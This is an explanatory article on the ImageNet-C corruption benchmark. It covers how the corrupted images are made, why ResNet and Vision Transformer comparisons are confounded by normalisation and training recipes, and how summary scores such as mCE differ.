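# ImageNet-C corruption benchmarks and how to compare ResNet and Vision Transformer results on them

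## What a corruption test measures and which models it compares

ImageNet-C is a benchmark that tests how many photographs in a fixed collection an image classifier still labels correctly after the photographs have been damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of distortion, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five strengths each. Many studies use the benchmark to compare a residual network (ResNet) with a Vision Transformer (ViT). These comparisons are harder to interpret than they look because the two models usually differ in several ways besides architecture.

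### Accuracy on clean and on damaged images

The ImageNet classification task has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A classifier gives each image one score per class, and its first guess is the class with the highest score. Top-1 error is the share of images for which that guess is wrong. Top-5 error counts a miss only when the correct class is not among the five with the highest scores. Clean accuracy is 100% minus the top-1 error on unaltered images. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had a clean error of 23.9%, so it classified roughly 38,000 of the 50,000 validation images correctly.

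Corruption robustness extends this to damaged inputs. Write f for the classifier, D for the distribution from which images x and labels y come, and C for a set of corruption functions c. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E over c∼C of [ P over (x, y)∼D ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

A corruption test applies each corruption to every image, records the model's accuracy, and averages the results over corruptions. The definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. The benchmark doesn't have these frequencies, so its headline score averages over the 15 corruption types instead.

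Adversarial robustness is a different quantity, although much of the literature calls it simply "robustness". Its usual form is

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P ( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ is its size and b is a small budget. The average has become a minimum. An attacker looks for the most harmful change within the budget, and does so with one particular classifier in view. Corruptions, by contrast, are model-agnostic, as Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, point out in their survey of the field: the fog on a photograph is the same fog whichever network receives it. That is what makes ImageNet-C convenient for comparisons, since every model can face identical files. It also limits what a good score means. An average can hide one corruption on which the model fails badly, and it puts no floor under performance against an attacker. Nor do heavy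 corruptions fit inside a small budget b, so a guarantee against small attacks would not cover them either.

Even when no attacker is involved, "robustness" has two senses. Wang and colleagues describe corruption robustness as withstanding corruption without a significant loss of performance, which concerns the drop from clean accuracy. The other sense is accuracy on the corrupted images. If corruption lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and another's from 60% to 45%, the first is more accurate on corrupted images, but the second loses less accuracy. ImageNet-C has a score for each sense, and the two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders.

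Both senses assume that the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, though they allow other distortions and standard augmentation such as cropping and mirroring. Besides fairness, their reason was that in earlier work they cite, fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not make it robust to other blurs. A model trained on the test distortions can therefore score well and still be fragile to other distortions.

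### Residual networks and Vision Transformers

A ResNet is a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a map called a channel, and each layer has many grids, so it produces many channels. The next layer does the same to those channels. ResNet-50 takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels and shrinks the maps in stages to 7 × 7 while increasing the number of channels to 2,048. It then averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

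In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer convolutional network had a higher validation error than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Its training error was also higher, so overfitting did not explain the difference. They added shortcuts that add a block's input x to the output of its two or three convolutional layers, F(x). The block computes y = F(x) + x, so its layers only have to learn a correction to the input, called the residual. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a validation error of 25.03%. ResNet-50 stacks 16 such blocks of three convolutions each.

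The Vision Transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first splits a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector, or token, of 768 numbers in the "Base" size, which has 86 million parameters. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, because nothing else in the design indicates where a patch came from, and puts an extra "class token" at the front. The tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. The first part, self-attention, computes for each token a set of weights over all the tokens in the image and forms the token's update from the weighted sum of their contents. The second part, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. Both parts have residual connections, as ResNets do. The network computes the class scores from the final state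 of the class token.

A convolution combines neighbouring values with the same fixed weights everywhere, while self-attention can combine distant patches from the first layer on, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe this as a difference in inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a design before training. Convolutions have two such assumptions built in, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn nearly all of this from data. When they trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. When they pretrained on 14 to 300 million images, the ViTs scored higher.

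Testing an explanation of why one design should cope better with snow or blur requires two models that differ in that design and little else. The first obstacle is that ResNets and Vision Transformers usually use different normalisation layers.

### What normalisation layers do

A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through a network so that they stay in a manageable range, which makes deep networks much easier to train. The common types share one formula:

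y = γ (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β.

The layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation (ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero), and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. These two affine parameters let the network undo the rescaling where that helps. The types of normalization layer differ in which numbers they use to compute the mean and variance.

Batch normalisation (BN), introduced in *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), computes the mean and variance for each channel over all positions and all images in the current training batch. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. To avoid this dependence when the model is in use, the layer switches after training to stored averages from the training data and becomes a fixed linear operation.

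*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced layer normalisation (LN), which takes the mean and variance over all the units of a layer for a single input. It therefore doesn't depend on the batch, and performs the same computation in training and testing, even with a batch of one. In a Transformer, LN normalises each token separately (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers without Normalization*). *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) introduced group normalisation (GN), which also stays within one image but splits the channels into groups, 32 by default, and normalises each group over all positions. With a single group, GN is the same as the convolutional form of LN.

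The table shows this calculation for a ResNet-50 stage with 256 channels of 56 × 56 positions, a batch of 64 images, and a ViT-Base.

| Layer | Mean and variance over | Numbers behind each mean | Source of the statistics in ordinary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, ResNet-50 | one channel, all positions, all images in the batch | 200,704 | stored training averages |
| GN, ResNet-50 | 8 channels, all positions, one image | 25,088 | the test image |
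| LN, ResNet-50 | all channels, all positions, one image | 802,816 | the test image |
| LN, ViT-Base | all 768 features of one token | 768 | the test token |

The last column matters most for corrupted images. If fog shifts the typical values in a channel, BN still subtracts the mean of clean training photographs, whereas GN and LN compute new statistics from the foggy image itself. Wu and He list this mismatch among BN's weaknesses. LN does not necessarily make a ViT immune to corruptions such as darkening, however. Ba and colleagues prove that multiplying the whole input of a layer with LN by a constant leaves its output unchanged, but a ViT adds its position embeddings before the first LN, and those do not darken with the image.

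Standard ResNets use batch normalisation (BN) and standard ViTs use layer normalisation (LN). Comparing them changes both architecture and normalisation, so a difference in their scores could come from either. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* and work with three public models: ResNet-50 with BN, ResNet-50 with group normalisation (GN), and ViT-Base with LN. The GN model is useful because it has the same architecture as the BN model but, like the ViT, normalises independently of the batch.

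Pairing ResNets with batch normalization (BN) and ViTs with layer normalization (LN) is a convention, and researchers can depart from it. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 under the same settings with BN, group normalization (GN) and LN, and got clean errors of 23.6%, 24.1% and 25.3% respectively. The ResNet baselines in the original ViT experiments used GN instead of BN. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) adopted Transformer design choices one at a time in a ResNet to produce ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses LN. Zhu and colleagues replaced every LN in a ViT-Base with a simple squashing function that computes no statistics, and clean accuracy was 82.5%, against 82.3% with LN. None of these figures measures corruption robustness, but models like these could be used to separate the effect of architecture from that of normalization.

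### Checkpoints and training recipes

An ImageNet-C test evaluates a checkpoint, one particular set of trained weights, rather than an architecture itself. Checkpoints usually come from a public library such as torchvision or timm. Each results from a training recipe: the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the schedule, the augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and the regularisation (measures against overfitting).

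Training recipes can change results substantially. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou changed only how they trained ResNet-50. The original recipe, with 90 passes through the training set and batches of 256 images, gives a clean accuracy of 75.3%. Their longest recipe, with 600 passes, batches of 2,048, a different optimiser and loss, and heavier augmentation that includes blending training images together, gives 80.4%. Random variation cannot explain this five-point gap, because the standard deviation was only about 0.1 points when they repeated their 300-pass recipe with 100 random seeds. A smaller problem with the comparison is that the old recipes use a test crop ratio of 0.875 and the new ones use 0.95, so the test images are also prepared differently.

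Before changing the architecture, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of contemporary vision Transformers, and its clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. They inferred that training techniques may explain a significant portion of the usual performance gap between ResNets and vision Transformers. This is relevant to corrupted images too, because Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the gains on them from AlexNet (the 2012 network that serves as the benchmark's reference) to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy in general.

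Training both architectures with the same recipe does not make a comparison neutral, though I would still choose that over two unrelated recipes. Wightman and colleagues warn that the best recipe for one design may not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can favour one side. In their results, ResNet-50 did best with the 600-pass recipe, while a ViT-Base did better with the 300-pass version.

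Models with the same architecture can also differ in their pretraining data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 85.30% accuracy on ImageNet for the larger ViT-L/16 after pretraining on 14 million public images, and 87.76% after pretraining on 303 million images from a private Google collection. "ViT-L/16" therefore refers to at least two models, and a table that gives only the architecture omits much of what produced the result.

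### Three questions that look alike

Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes a trained model during testing, using the test images but not their labels, whereas the models discussed so far stay fixed. Some methods replace BN's stored statistics with ones computed from the test images. Others adjust a few weights, often the affine parameters, to make the model's predictions more confident.

When adaptation is involved, ImageNet-C results can bear on three questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

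Which architecture is more robust is a causal question. Answering it requires ResNets and ViTs that match in training recipe, pretraining data, size, normalisation and image preparation, or enough variants to estimate how much each of these factors contributes.

Running two released checkpoints on the same files, with the preprocessing each requires, is enough to show which is more robust. The result is useful to anyone choosing a model to deploy, and it holds whatever causes the difference, but it does not show whether attention or convolution is more robust.

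The adaptation method that helps more is the one that improves more on the unadapted model, provided every method starts from the same checkpoint and runs on the same test images in the same order. A method could add 20 points to a weak ResNet and still leave it below an unadapted ViT.

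## How the corrupted images are made

Every ImageNet-C image begins as one of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. These come in many sizes, so the program that builds the dataset first converts each one to 224 × 224 pixels. The usual ImageNet preparation scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and crops the centre. A corruption function then changes the pixels of the cropped image, using its settings for a given severity from 1 to 5. The program saves the result as a JPEG file with the original photograph's label. Fifteen corruption types at five severities each produce 75 corrupted copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in total.

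Nine of the 15 functions use random numbers, so each damages two photographs slightly differently even at the same severity. Each fog cloud, for example, is unique to its image. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted this variation because real corruptions also vary at a fixed intensity. The corrupted images are saved as files, so every model is tested on the same ones and the comparison stays fair.

The settings below come from YAMLE, a Python library that contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's public code. YAMLE has separate settings for ImageNet-sized images, for 64 × 64 images and for images of 32 × 32 or smaller. The values here are for ImageNet-sized images unless stated otherwise. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and most of the corruption functions use a scale from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity).

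### Noise and blur

Gaussian noise, which imitates the grain of photographs taken in low light, is the simplest function to write out in full:

x′ = clip(x + σz, 0, 1).

Here x is a colour value and z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, separately for each colour value of each pixel. The clip operation raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. Severity changes only σ, the standard deviation of the noise, which is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5. On the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, σ ranges from about 20 to about 97. At severity 5, clipping sets roughly 19% of mid-grey values to 0 or 1.

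Shot noise occurs because a sensor counts individual photons, and the count fluctuates. The function draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean cx, divides it by c, and replaces the pixel value x with the result. The noise has a standard deviation of √(x/c), so bright areas become grainier than dark ones and pure black stays black. The constant c falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5.

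Impulse noise imitates bit errors. It sets a randomly chosen 3% of colour values to 0 or 1 at severity 1, rising to 27% at severity 5. Because it treats red, green and blue separately, the specks are coloured.

The blur functions mix neighbouring pixels. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by averaging each pixel with its neighbours inside a disc, whose radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels as severity increases. Glass blur imitates a frosted window by blurring the image slightly, swapping pixels with random neighbours up to a few pixels away, and blurring the image again. Motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera by averaging pixels along a line at a random angle.

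Zoom blur averages the photograph with enlarged copies of itself, which imitates the blur from a camera moving quickly towards the object. The largest copy is about 10% bigger than the original at severity 1 and 30% bigger at severity 5. Enlargement shifts the middle of the picture less than the edges, so the middle stays sharper.

### Weather and digital distortions

The snow function scatters random flakes over an empty layer and smears them in one direction. It whitens the photograph and adds the layer to it twice, the second time rotated 180 degrees. Frost is the only corruption type that uses other photographs. Its function takes a random crop from a picture of ice crystals and adds it to the original photograph. The photograph is multiplied by 1 and the ice by 0.4 at severity 1, and by 0.6 and 0.75 respectively at severity 5.

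Fog needs a cloud texture, which the function builds with the diamond-square algorithm. This starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the midpoints, giving each one the average of its neighbours plus a random offset that shrinks as the grid gets finer. If F is the texture, c the strength of the fog and m the highest value in the photograph, the result is

x′ = (x + cF) · m / (m + c).

The last factor keeps the sum within range but also reduces the photograph's contrast. With m = 1, the photograph keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 (c = 1.5) and 25% at severity 5 (c = 3). Much of fog's difficulty therefore comes from lost contrast, in addition to the bright, uneven pattern laid over the photograph.

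Hendrycks and Dietterich class brightness as a weather corruption because it varies with daylight. The brightness function converts the image to hue, saturation and value, then lightens it by adding between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value. No corruption in the benchmark only darkens the image.

Contrast belongs to the digital group, though in practice it also depends on lighting and the object's colour. The corruption moves every colour value towards the image's mean for that colour. At severity 1 a value keeps 40% of its distance from the mean, and at severity 5 it keeps only 5%. Elastic transformation stretches and contracts parts of the image. Pixelation normally appears when software enlarges a low-resolution picture, and the benchmark reproduces it by shrinking the image and enlarging it again. At severity 5 this means shrinking a 224-pixel image to 56 pixels wide. JPEG compression saves the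 image at a low quality setting, which discards fine detail and leaves visible square blocks.

The table lists the types whose strength comes down to one main number.

| Corruption type | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | constant c (lower is noisier) | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
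| Defocus blur | disc radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fog | strength c | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pixelation | width after shrinking, as a share | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Fog has the same strength at severities 3 and 4. The two levels differ in a separate setting that controls how quickly the random offsets shrink, which gives the clouds at severity 4 more fine structure.

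### What a severity level means

The benchmark's designers set these numbers by hand for each type, without a common measure of damage, so severity 3 fog and severity 3 JPEG compression are not equally hard. Even two kinds of noise differ in strength at the same severity. At severity 3, shot noise is weaker than Gaussian noise for colour values below about 0.39 and stronger above that. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog hides an object's class more often than a change of brightness does, so their headline score, the mean corruption error (mCE), divides each model's errors by those of a reference network.

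The step between severity levels can also vary within a type. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each level, while brightness rises by equal amounts. Elastic transformation switches from distorting the whole image to mostly local distortion at severity 3. In YAMLE's settings for a 224-pixel image, severities 1 and 2 warp the whole picture by moving three reference points at random, by up to 22 and 45 pixels respectively. From severity 3 onwards, the points move by less than 5 pixels, and a fine local ripple causes most of the distortion. A graph of accuracy against severity for this type therefore mixes two distortions, and accuracy may not fall smoothly.

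At the highest severity, the object may no longer be visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich illustrate the range with a picture of a frog under impulse noise and describe the corruptions as running from "negligible to pulverizing". At severity 5, the contrast corruption reduces the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image to about 13. Two shades less than 20 levels apart can then be saved as the same number, so no classifier can distinguish them.

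How strongly to corrupt the images depends on what a study is meant to measure. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) examines steering, which means editing a model's internal representation of an image to remove one feature, such as the trace of shot noise. One of its measures is whether the edit restores the accuracy the model had on the clean photographs. A harmless corruption would leave nothing to repair, so the researchers pick the most degrading ones. The measure is informative only if the object is still recognisable in the corrupted image.

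Studies of test-time adaptation often use only severity 5. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier adaptation papers in doing this and uses 750,000 images, one-fifth of the full set. Running two models on the same severity-5 files compares them fairly on heavy corruption, but it does not show which handles light fog or mild blur better. Some of the errors are also on images in which the object is barely visible.

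### Rules for training and tuning

Hendrycks and Dietterich have relaxed their request to keep the 15 corruption types out of training. Their 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the published version, which superseded the draft a year later, they discourage the practice and ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the corruptions. Researchers may therefore report a score from a model trained on the test corruptions, but they need to label it because it doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

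The rule is easy to break by accident. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, using the AutoAugment augmentation scheme. They did not know that its default settings for CIFAR-10 alter brightness and contrast, which they later judged to amount to training on two of the test corruptions. They disclosed the overlap and warned against comparing their figures directly with other published results. They still compared two of their own models, which was reasonable because both had the same exposure to those corruptions.

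Such overlap can also distort a comparison between a ResNet and a ViT. Training recipes differ in their augmentations, which commonly include brightness and contrast changes. If only one model is trained with these changes, it has an advantage on two of the 15 corruption types that is unrelated to its architecture.

Researchers also need images on which to choose settings such as a learning rate. Choosing them on the 15 test types would tailor the method to the test, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four held-out corruptions, one for each group:

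- Speckle noise, for the noise group, is random noise whose strength is proportional to the pixel's own value.
- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, in which distant pixels count for less.
- Spatter, the weather type, covers parts of the image with drops, as on a wet or dirty lens. In the code, severities 1 to 3 produce water, and severities 4 and 5 produce mud.
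- Saturate, for the digital group, changes the strength of the colours. Severities 1 and 2 drain the picture almost to grey, whereas severities 3 to 5 exaggerate its colours.

These four types do not keep tuning completely separate from testing. Speckle noise resembles shot noise, since both grow with brightness, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. A method tuned on the held-out types is therefore indirectly tuned to some of the 15 test types. The effect is much smaller than that of tuning on the test images themselves, but a gain on defocus blur after tuning on Gaussian blur is weaker evidence of general robustness than a gain on frost, for example.

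Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, reversed the roles of the two sets. They trained small "teacher" networks to withstand the 15 types, then used them to guide "student" networks trained only on clean images. Because the teachers had been trained on the usual test corruptions, they tested the students on the held-out four. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, averaged over clean and corrupted images, rose from 52.03% to 57.39%. The choice of test was sound, but the resulting figures do not belong in a table with ordinary results on the 15 types.

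Studies may average different numbers of corruption types, so the count is also worth checking. The corruption functions are available as a package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The package's documentation lists all 19 types together and notes that the last four are for validation. Looping over the whole list would include those four in the test score. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions.

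### Stored files and regenerated images

Anyone with the ImageNet photographs can run the corruption functions and feed the results straight to a model without saving them. In the benchmark's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Hendrycks strongly recommends the released files instead, because they make an evaluation deterministic and consistent. Images generated in memory use new random numbers, and they also lack the light JPEG compression of the released files. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and noise is almost all fine detail, so compression removes some of the noise from a released image and adds a second, milder distortion.

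Storage affects low-contrast images too. If the released files kept fractional pixel values, a network could in principle undo a twentyfold loss of contrast by multiplying the differences from the mean by 20. But the files store whole numbers, so rounding has already destroyed some of those differences.

Rewriting the functions can change the images further. YAMLE's motion blur doesn't use the external graphics library that the original code needed, and its glass blur moves all the pixels at once instead of one at a time. Its frost function stops with an error on images larger than 64 × 64, and its fog function needs a width that is a power of two, which 224 is not. YAMLE's code therefore could not have produced the released fog and frost files, though it is a good guide to the settings.

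TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, distributes its own regenerated version of ImageNet-C, with images of 224 × 224 pixels and fixed random numbers. Results on it are repeatable but not necessarily equal to results on the original files. A later release corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding, so two studies using the TensorFlow version may have used different images.

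Published baselines suggest how large such discrepancies can be. The benchmark's instructions list an mCE of 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50 (lower is better), but note that a group led by Lopes had a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6%. That group's augmentation method reached 74.3%, which is 6.3 points better than its own baseline but 2.4 points better than the listed one. Fischer and Alemi cite the same group for their remark that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C.

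The image files may not explain the whole 3.9-point gap between the baselines, since the two networks may also have been trained differently. But the gap is larger than the 3.3-point improvement over ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich found for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with many more connections between layers. Copying a baseline from another paper can therefore hide a real difference between architectures or create a false one. Fischer and Alemi took both their data preparation and the matching AlexNet errors from one earlier study, which at least keeps the model and AlexNet errors used to calculate the mCE consistent.

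Some evaluations use only 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs to save time. Their results depend partly on which photographs the researchers picked, and this sampling error adds to the differences already described.

### Image size and the smaller versions

The released images are 224 × 224 pixels, but not all models take input of that size. Ordinary ImageNet test code scales a photograph to 256 pixels and crops the middle 224. ImageNet-C files have already been through this step, so repeating it enlarges the corrupted image by 14% and cuts away almost a quarter of its area. For a ViT built for 384 × 384 input, the image must be enlarged even more. Each grain of noise then covers more than one pixel, so the ViT receives a coarser distortion than a ResNet that takes the file at its original size.

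Shrinking has a stronger effect. The networks in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) take 64 × 64 pixel images, and the researchers avoided ImageNet-C because downscaling could have altered the corruptions. In a rough calculation, averaging an image from 224 down to 64 pixels per side merges about 12 pixels into one and divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 3.5. Severity-5 Gaussian noise would drop from 0.38 to about 0.11, below the 0.12 that YAMLE lists for severity 3 at that size.

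In Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, the corruptions are applied directly to 64 × 64 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide an edition with larger images for the Inception family of networks.

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruption types to 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, with weaker settings. The standard deviation of their Gaussian noise runs from 0.04 to 0.10, so even the highest severity is milder than severity 2 on ImageNet-C. These sets are popular because experiments on them are quick, but Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in their 2018 draft that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, so a ViT that beats a ResNet on CIFAR-10-C may lose to it on ImageNet-C.

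## From 75 error rates to one score

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C produces 75 top-1 error rates, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. Researchers usually condense them into one number, using formulas that give very different results. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested scores 76.7 on one formula, 105.0 on another and about 61 on a third.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

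Write E(s, c) for a model's error on corruption type c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's error on the same images. The corruption error (CE) of the model on that type is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. The CEs and the mCE are usually multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption type. ResNet-50's CE for brightness is 57, so it makes 57 mistakes on brightened images for every 100 that AlexNet makes.

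The formula adds up a model's error rates across the five severities before dividing by AlexNet's total, so one percentage point of error counts the same at severity 1 as at severity 5. Dividing at each severity and then averaging the five ratios would give the mild severities more weight, because AlexNet makes fewer mistakes there.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its error rate on a corruption type is, on average, 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it mislabels 76.7% of the images. A classifier that got every image wrong would have an mCE of about 129, because AlexNet gets some of them right. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. ResNet-50 therefore makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but on average only about 23% fewer on a corruption type.

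Relative mCE measures how much accuracy a model loses when the images are corrupted. Its formula subtracts the clean error from the model's error at every severity and does the same for AlexNet:

Relative CE(c) = Σ over s of [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ over s of [A(s, c) − A(clean)].

The relative mCE is the average of the 15 values. The original paper's formula has no brackets around the difference, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted once from the sum of five errors. The published results show that it is subtracted from each of the five. For JPEG compression, ResNet-50's CE of 77 corresponds to a mean error of 46.7%, which is 22.8 points above its clean error. AlexNet's error rises by 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. The ratio of the two increases is about 133%, which matches the 132 listed by Hendrycks and Dietterich to within rounding. Subtracting the clean error only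 once would give about 81%.

### Plain averages

Two other summaries don't normalize by AlexNet's error rates. The all-severity average is the mean of the 75 error rates. The severity-5 average, common in adaptation papers, is the mean of the 15 error rates at the highest severity. Papers report each average as either error or accuracy.

The table gives the scores of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50. The plain averages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded CEs.

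| Summary | What goes into it | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| mCE | all 75 errors, divided by AlexNet's error on each type | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | rise over clean error, divided by AlexNet's rise | 105.0 |
| All-severity average error | all 75 errors, equally weighted | about 61 |
| All-severity average accuracy | 100 minus the average error | about 39 |
| Severity-5 average | 15 of the 75 errors | not recoverable from the CEs |

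Mixing these conventions in one table can make a weaker model look stronger. Fischer and Alemi report an mCE of 77.7 and a plain average of 61.5 for one of their ResNet-50s. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, has an mCE of 62.2 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results. A reader who compared the 61.5 with the 62.2 would conclude that the two networks were about equally good, though their mCEs are more than 15 points apart. This mistake is easy to make because Fischer and Alemi call the plain average the "average corruption error", which is easily confused with "mean corruption error", the full name of mCE.

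No fixed factor converts one summary into another. Suppose model A has errors of 25%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 85% on one corruption type as severity increases, and model B has 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70%. Model A has the lower average error (48% against 56%), but model B's error is 15 points lower at severity 5.

Two mCEs may also not be comparable if they were calculated with different AlexNet errors. If AlexNet's error on each corruption type were 2% lower in relative terms, ResNet-50's mCE would rise from 76.7 to 78.3, even with the same ResNet-50 errors.

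Software can also mix conventions. OpenMMLab's *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error 源代码*, source code from an open-source computer vision toolbox, stores one AlexNet error per corruption type, averaged over all severities, but does not check which severities it receives. If someone runs it on severity-5 images alone, it divides the model's severity-5 errors by AlexNet's all-severity errors, and the result is neither an mCE nor a severity-5 average. It also averages over whichever of the 15 corruption types it finds, so a missing folder changes the score without a warning.

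### Dividing by AlexNet's error is a weighting

Both sums in the CE formula have five terms, so replacing them with means changes nothing. With Ē(c) for the model's mean error on a type and Ā(c) for AlexNet's,

mCE = Σ over c of Ē(c) / (15 · Ā(c)).

mCE is a weighted sum of the model's errors, with a weight of 1/(15 · Ā(c)) for each corruption type. The types on which AlexNet has the lowest error therefore count most. In OpenMMLab's code, AlexNet's mean error is 0.564592 for brightness and 0.922640 for impulse noise, and all 15 values match the rounded ones in Hendrycks and Dietterich's appendix. Each percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.77 points to that type's CE and 0.118 points to mCE, while each percentage point on impulse noise adds 1.08 and 0.072.

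The table lists these weights with the CEs of four networks. VGG-19 is a 19-layer convolutional network without shortcuts, and Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it with and without BN.

| Corruption type | AlexNet's mean error (%) | mCE points per percentage point | VGG-19 | VGG-19 with BN | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 0.075 | 89 | 82 | 87 | 80 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 0.075 | 91 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
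| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 0.072 | 95 | 88 | 91 | 83 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 0.081 | 89 | 82 | 84 | 75 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 0.081 | 98 | 94 | 91 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 0.085 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 78 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 0.084 | 90 | 86 | 89 | 80 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 0.077 | 89 | 80 | 86 | 78 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 0.081 | 86 | 78 | 84 | 75 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 0.081 | 75 | 69 | 78 | 66 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 0.118 | 68 | 61 | 69 | 57 |
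| Contrast | 85.3 | 0.078 | 80 | 74 | 78 | 71 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 0.103 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 0.093 | 102 | 85 | 80 | 77 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 0.110 | 94 | 83 | 85 | 77 |

The weighting can reverse a close ranking. Suppose two models have identical errors on 13 types. On brightness and impulse noise, model A has errors of 30% and 70%, and model B has 34% and 65%. Over these two types, model B has a lower average error (49.5% against 50%) but a higher mean CE (65.3 against 64.5), because its four extra points of error on brightness raise mCE more than its five fewer points on noise lower it. Including the other 13 types shrinks both gaps without changing their direction. For these two types, the ranking reverses whenever the drop in noise error is between 1 and 1.63 times the rise in brightness error.

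Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one with 100% error on everything, which would make mCE the plain average of the error rates. Any baseline puts the corruption types on a common scale, but the example shows that the choice of baseline can change which of two similar models ranks first.

One argument for the weighting is that mCE treats equal proportional improvements equally. Halving AlexNet's error rate lowers CE by 50 points on every corruption type, though this means a drop of 28 percentage points on brightness and 46 on impulse noise. However, the weights come from the performance of one 2012 network, and like equal weights they ignore how common each corruption is in practice.

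### VGG-19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121

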